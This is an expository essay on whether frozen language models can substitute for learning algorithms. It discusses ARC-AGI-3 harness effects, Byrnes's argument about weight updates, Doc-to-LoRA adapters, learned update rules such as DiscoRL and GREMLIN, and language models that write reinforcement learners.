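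By September 2026, the best score had risen to 62.7% on one test set-up and 99.9% on another, both by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. The difference comes from the harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two versions:

- The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep.
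- The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

Suppose a model works out on level 1 that touching a blue square reverses the controls. In the Standard harness, the model loses this discovery unless it writes it in its notes. In the other harness, the discovery can remain available even if the model doesn't write it down. Both harnesses use the same weights, so the 37-point gap reflects how well each one preserves what the model has learned during play.

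The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also warns against comparing 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had already tripled Sol's scores. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

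Memory can't explain all of the progress, since Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol in the same Standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for them. This resembles searching for a short program that explains the observations, although Astra doesn't have to keep a weighted mixture of all the programs that do so, as Solomonoff induction does.

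Astra must have learned the rules of these games during play, without any change to its weights. But most of the information probably came from watching how the grid changed, since finishing a level is rare. Q-learning and bandit algorithms learn from the rewards themselves. The games also require a different kind of exploration from a noisy bandit, because one action can show what a button does, while it takes many pulls to tell whether an arm gives a reward 60% or 40% of the time. The ARC-AGI-3 results refute any general claim that language models cannot explore, but they do not show whether Astra would return to an arm after one unlucky pull.

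## Whether a frozen language model can replace a learning algorithm

A model with fixed weights can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Whether it can also replace a learning algorithm depends on what "replace" means. It could mean only matching the algorithm's results on a known family of tasks, continuing to improve over long experience in a new domain as the algorithm would, or learning so well from its context that nobody needs to update its weights again.

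Networks have matched explicit algorithms on known families of tasks. A six-layer transformer predicted as well as context tree weighting, and Zighem and Vie's network needed fewer episodes than UCB-VI on small grids, although ordinary code did the network's counting. But the test tasks resembled the training tasks, and the tests were short. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. A language model normally lacks this ability because it remembers nothing from earlier conversations.

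### The argument from weight updates

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, argued in 2026 that imitation cannot teach a frozen model to keep improving in this way. His example is a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Suppose one starts with random weights and steadily improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. A transformer trains on the record of this run by predicting the Q-network's next action. Its weights are then frozen, and it continues the game. Byrnes predicts that the transformer will not discover better strategies over the next ten million moves, although the Q-network might.

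His reasoning has five premises:

- A learning algorithm can get from random weights to expert skill because later weight changes build on earlier ones.
- An imitator can converge only on something it can represent.
- Solomonoff induction can represent the Q-network together with its update rule, so it converges on them. A transformer can represent only what a forward pass computes with fixed weights, so it converges on the nearest such function.
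- No practical forward pass can reproduce what the Q-network becomes after millions of updates.
- A chain of thought doesn't help, because every new token comes from another pass through the same weights.

He concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, with code that changes actual weights.

The claim about Solomonoff induction follows from the regret bound, because a fairly short program can describe the Q-network, its random starting weights and its update rule. The program computes the final weights from the experience, so it doesn't have to contain them. The claim about the transformer is somewhat optimistic, since training may not find even the nearest function that a forward pass can compute.

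Byrnes accepts that a forward pass can imitate a few gradient steps, as von Oswald and colleagues showed. He thinks that a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying introductory category theory. But he thinks it can't imitate the process of learning in a way that would carry over to someone spending years on a field absent from the training data. He also denies that the argument shows language models are stupid or can never reach superintelligence.

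### Experience, memory and successive updates

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small Q-networks on four Atari games as a baseline for another method. Each network read the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of the screen. It had two hidden layers of 64 units, for a total of 13,586 weights in a game with 18 actions. Each network made four million decisions, or about 74 hours of play at the console's normal speed, and updated its weights once every 16 decisions.

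For the language model, *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) measured the memory that the two-billion-weight Gemma 2 needed to answer a question about a 128,000-token text. Most of this memory holds the keys and values that attention computes for each token. The table assumes that every byte, action and reward takes one token.

| | Q-network | Language model with a 128,000-token input |
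|---|---|---|
| Experience it can use | 4 million decisions | About 1,000 decisions |
| State that changes | 13,586 weights (54 kilobytes) | More than 12 gigabytes |
| Successive updates | About 250,000 | 26 layers in each pass |

A thousand decisions cover about a minute of play. A window of a million tokens would hold less than nine minutes, and the whole run would take 520 million tokens. A more compact format could leave out the bytes that didn't change, but even at one token per decision, the run would take four million tokens.

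The language model has plenty of memory, however. Its changing state is more than 200,000 times as large as the Q-network's weights, and its window could hold the finished Q-network written out as numbers. But the window can't hold the whole history, and the model can't keep revising what it has stored. It never changes a token's keys and values after computing them, whereas the Q-network revises its weights a quarter of a million times. The Q-network stores only its latest 32,768 steps for reuse, and older steps survive only through their effect on the weights.

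Long experience helps more on some tasks than on others. In Gaspard's tests, the Q-networks' average score on Space Invaders rose only from 291 after 500,000 decisions to 297 after four million. On LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, it rose from 76 to 188. A frozen model that stopped improving early would look almost as good as the Q-network on Space Invaders and much worse on LunarLander.

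### Copying the algorithm or only its results

A forward pass may be able to reproduce the result of millions of updates without retracing them. The premise that it can't assumes that it has to retrace them. In the regression example, gradient descent took ten layers to get close to the right weight, while the least-squares formula gave it directly. A transformer also learned to evaluate chess positions in one pass without Stockfish's search, though not quite as well as Stockfish. The number of steps an algorithm takes is therefore not the minimum needed to get its result.

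Such shortcuts must come from training. If the training tasks include many Atari-like games, a network might learn to turn a short record of play into a good policy without anything resembling Q-learning. In a domain unlike any of the training tasks, there is no reason to expect the network to have learned a shortcut that works there, while Q-learning doesn't need one. The premise is therefore weak for familiar tasks and much stronger for improvement in a new domain.

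Byrnes complains that researchers studying in-context reinforcement learning rarely distinguish learning how to learn from learning what the teacher learned. Suppose you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, and then you beat the same opponent on your second attempt. You learned faster than your friend, but only because you had seen the winning strategy.

Byrnes proposes a test of whether an imitator has learned how to learn or has only copied strategies. Experimenters would train it only on the early part of each learning history, before the teacher reaches its best performance. If the teacher's score eventually rises to 100 but the records stop at 40, an imitator that has only copied strategies should level off near 40, while one that has learned how to learn should keep improving. In the discussion of his argument, a commenter cited the transformer agents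 of Kirsch and colleagues as having surpassed their teacher. Byrnes replied that their training data probably included the teacher's later, better play, and the commenter agreed that the cited graph did not settle the matter.

Another commenter trained an LSTM to imitate UCB on bandit problems for 50 steps and reported that it kept learning until step 100. Algorithm Distillation also did well on bandits whose rewards made the best policies from training fail. Both results are evidence against the claim that imitators only repeat what their teachers found. But a bandit learner only needs to track a count and an average for each arm, so these results provide little evidence about imitating an algorithm with thousands of interdependent weights.

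### Notes, long reasoning and broad pretraining

One reply is that changes to the context can substitute for changes to the weights. A model can write what it has learned to a file and read it later. A defender of this view in the discussion saw little difference in principle between changing the weights and changing the stored keys and values, since both affect how the model computes its next token.

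Byrnes answers that stored information is not the same as understanding. He imagines giving someone from 30,000 BC a database of facts from a thousand textbooks and asking for a cheaper laser-based distance sensor. A rule about the safe energy of a laser pulse would mean nothing to a person who had never heard of a laser, and they would need years of study before the database became useful.

Byrnes applies the same point to language models in a thought experiment. Developers train a model on text with everything about linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Within one pass, each layer can build only on the layers below it, so there may be too few layers to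 construct these ideas one after another. If the model writes notes, the next pass has to interpret them with the same weights it uses to interpret the textbooks. As Byrnes acknowledges, nobody has run the experiment.

A model that starts afresh on each pass can still solve the problem of the five cups by writing down each arrangement and continuing from it in the next pass. However, its weights already contain the rule for combining an arrangement with a shuffle. For a new concept, the model would have to write text that supplies the missing rule in a form its early layers can use immediately.

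The defender thinks reinforcement learning could teach models to do this. A model might write several explanations suited to its own way of reading, notice which fail, and return to the best one later. He grants that current models are bad at building such representations and that the process could be very inefficient. His argument shows that learning this way is possible in principle, but not how much a model could learn.

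A theorem shows that transformers with long chains of thought can run any polynomial-time program, so a language model could write out every step of deep Q-learning. For Gaspard's network, writing all the weights after each update would take about 3.4 billion numbers, and the updates themselves would need more than a trillion multiplications. Ordinary hardware does those multiplications quickly, but a language model would have to generate text for them. Byrnes accepts that this is possible but considers it irrelevant, because the model could carry out the steps without understanding what they achieve. The results would still be right, but the Q-learning algorithm would be doing the learning, and the language model would only be running it slowly, using the text as memory.

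The last reply is that most tasks require little new learning because pretraining has already covered so much. One commenter compared Q-learning with software projects that take a person eight hours. Such a project can involve learning an unfamiliar codebase, and ten years ago few people would have expected a frozen network to complete one. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do the project by recombining what they already knew.

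The two sides therefore agree that broad pretraining can make extensive learning unnecessary for some valuable tasks, but they disagree about how many tasks still require it. The defender of learning from context thinks that automating AI research might require few ideas outside existing fields such as statistics and computer science. Byrnes is more interested in new fields of science, whose concepts pretraining can't supply. The earlier result that no prompt can reliably prepare a Bayesian predictor for a task outside its training distribution partly supports him, but it doesn't show where pretraining stops being enough.

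### Updating weights during use

If context is not enough, a system can keep changing its weights after deployment, but new learning may overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the earlier example of a model that predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, gradient descent fitted the input (1, 1) with target 2 by setting both weights to 1. If the model then trains only on the input (1, 0) with target 0, a changes to 0 and b stays at 1, so the model predicts 1 for the original input instead of 2. Training on both examples together would have led to a = 0 and b = 2, which fits both. A Q-network's store of recent steps reduces forgetting by mixing older experience into each update.

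Test-time training makes gradient updates while a model is in use. One version, context distillation, trains a copy of a model to answer questions without a document as the original does with the document in its context. Afterwards the copy can answer questions about the document from its weights alone. But each new document requires another round of training, and someone has to choose the training questions.

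Doc-to-LoRA replaces this training with one pass through a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the document as input and produces a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small correction to the language model's weights. Correcting each entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix separately would take a million numbers. A rank-8 adapter computes the correction by multiplying a 1,000 by 8 matrix by an 8 by 1,000 matrix, which takes only 16,000 numbers.

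Charakorn and colleagues tested this on questions that require combining facts from a long text. In the table, 100% is the score of the same model when it can read the text directly.

| How the weights change | Relative score | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the actual test question | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Gradient descent on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |
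| Gradient descent on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds |

The method in the first row is the only one given the test question in advance, so Doc-to-LoRA did best among those that could work in practice. In a simpler test, a hypernetwork trained on texts of at most 256 tokens produced adapters that let the language model recall a number hidden in about 40,000 tokens, five times its normal window. The adapter used less than 50 megabytes of memory, while reading a 128,000-token text directly took more than 12 gigabytes.

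Doc-to-LoRA uses a hypernetwork to turn a document into an adapter for a language model, which saves much of the computing resources that a long context requires. It doesn't show that the model learns more than it could from the context, because the hypernetwork is trained to imitate a model that has the document in its context. In use, the hypernetwork and the original language model stay frozen, and only the adapter changes. When a commenter offered Doc-to-LoRA as a counterexample, Byrnes replied that it was not continual learning in his sense, which requires building new understanding on earlier understanding.

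Newer systems apply the method to larger models and to agents. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens at every step, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. If its errors were independent, it would recite 20 tokens perfectly only about 4% of the time. The test also measures recall rather than a new skill. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to verbal feedback. This is closer to learning from experience, although a supervisor supplies the feedback.

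Storing a separate adapter for each document also becomes impractical as documents keep arriving. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that adapters from ordinary fine-tuning on different documents point in nearly unrelated directions, while those from hypernetworks are much more alike. They got better results when they combined the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents and generated one adapter from the combination than when they merged finished adapters. An adapter of fixed size still has limited capacity, so it can't absorb an endless stream of documents without losing information.

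Repeated fine-tuning avoids that limit by changing the main weights. A model could solve problems using its context, select its best work, train on it, and repeat. The results with generated questions show how much harm poorly chosen training data can do, so the selection matters. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* also cites experiments by Lampinen and colleagues in which language models often generalised more broadly from information in their context than from the same kind of information acquired through fine-tuning. The review suggests that fine-tuning may fit a narrow set of tasks too closely.

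Further training does not always cause severe forgetting. Bloem's pretrained transformer kept much of its ability on other data after he trained it further on Wikipedia or computer code. But this was only one more round of training, and a system that learned for years would need thousands. Byrnes accepts that repeated fine-tuning would be real continual learning by his definition, with gradient descent as the component that learns. He doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to develop useful new concepts. A commenter pointed to a recent system that improves at mathematics through repeated fine-tuning, but that system relies on a program to check which proofs are valid, whereas human mathematicians made progress long before such programs existed.

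### Learned update rules

A frozen network can also replace a learning algorithm's update rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes such a rule, trained entirely on toy environments. Agents using it could learn to play complex Atari games, though not as well as leading agents.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale with DiscoRL. Each agent in DiscoRL has its own network, which outputs action probabilities and additional predictions with no fixed meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for the agent's outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The researchers train many agents in different environments and adjust the meta-network so that agents trained on its targets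 earn more reward. They then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The rule worked in domains that were not used to discover it, including Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that it outperformed or competed with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that it improved as they added environments. It also worked for agents with many more weights than the agents used to discover it.

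This is the strongest case of a frozen network replacing a hand-written learning rule, but it doesn't remove weight updates. Luo and Li (2026) explain in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that when the rule is frozen, the agent's policy, its stored experience and the rule's own internal state can still change.

DiscoRL weakens one of Byrnes's supporting claims. He thinks searching over learning algorithms takes so much computation that even ambitious searches cover only about 100 bits of choices. DiscoRL searched over all the weights of a neural network. Gaspard reports that the search for the version called Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, but each new agent can reuse the result.

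Gaspard tried to discover a learning rule with less compute, using 16 games generated by random neural networks. The table compares the resulting rule, GREMLIN, with Disco103, a deep Q-network, and GREMLIN's own meta-network before training. Each score is the average of five agents after four million decisions, and higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
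| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six games, although it was discovered without human-designed games. It was also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents it trained scored between 271 and 284, but the other two scored 19 and 34, far below agents trained with the untrained rule. The Q-network beat Disco103 on four of the six games. Disco103 was at a disadvantage because its designers developed it with larger agents that learn from images, but the comparison shows that a learned rule's advantage can depend on the kind of agent it trains.

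Luo and Li tested Disco103 on tasks where an agent learns alongside a partner, and measured which of the two had improved. In a short navigation task, the pair's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained Disco103 agent with the partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before any training. The gain therefore came from the partner or from habits that worked only for that pair. Agents using Disco103 initially trailed those using a standard hand-written algorithm, but overtook them with eight times as much training, including with unfamiliar partners.

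### Language models that write the learner

A language model can also write a learning algorithm as code and run it. If someone asks it to master Breakout, it can write the code for a deep Q-network, train the network for four million decisions, and use the result to play. The combined system improves over long experience as well as the Q-network does, although the language model's weights never change. The learning happens in the Q-network's weights, while the language model does the programmer's job.

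Researchers have started to use language models to design new algorithms as well as to write standard ones. According to the summary *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly has language models modify programs and keeps promising versions, to find algorithms for games with hidden information. The discovered algorithms outperformed the best existing methods, and one of them discounts past results at a rate that depends on how volatile they are. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to discover reinforcement learning algorithms, including training a network as the update rule and asking a language model for proposals. They compared both how well the approaches perform and the resources each one requires.

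*DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks for testing automated discovery of this kind. In one task, a language model improves a reinforcement learning program on the Atari games Breakout and Freeway, and the program is then tested on games the model has not seen. An automatic system also rewrites the language model's instructions based on earlier attempts. According to one set of instructions, the starting scores were about 70 on Breakout and 62 on Freeway, and the version that did best on an unseen game scored about 83 and 62. The Breakout gain may partly reflect chance, because it is smaller than the starting scores' standard deviation of 22.

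The system learns at two levels. Within each attempt, gradient descent changes the weights of the agent that plays the games. Between attempts, the system accumulates experience as text in the instructions, with advice to use a hidden layer of 128 to 192 units and a moderate amount of random exploration. A frozen language model can use these lessons, but it would have had nothing to learn from if the agents had not trained first.
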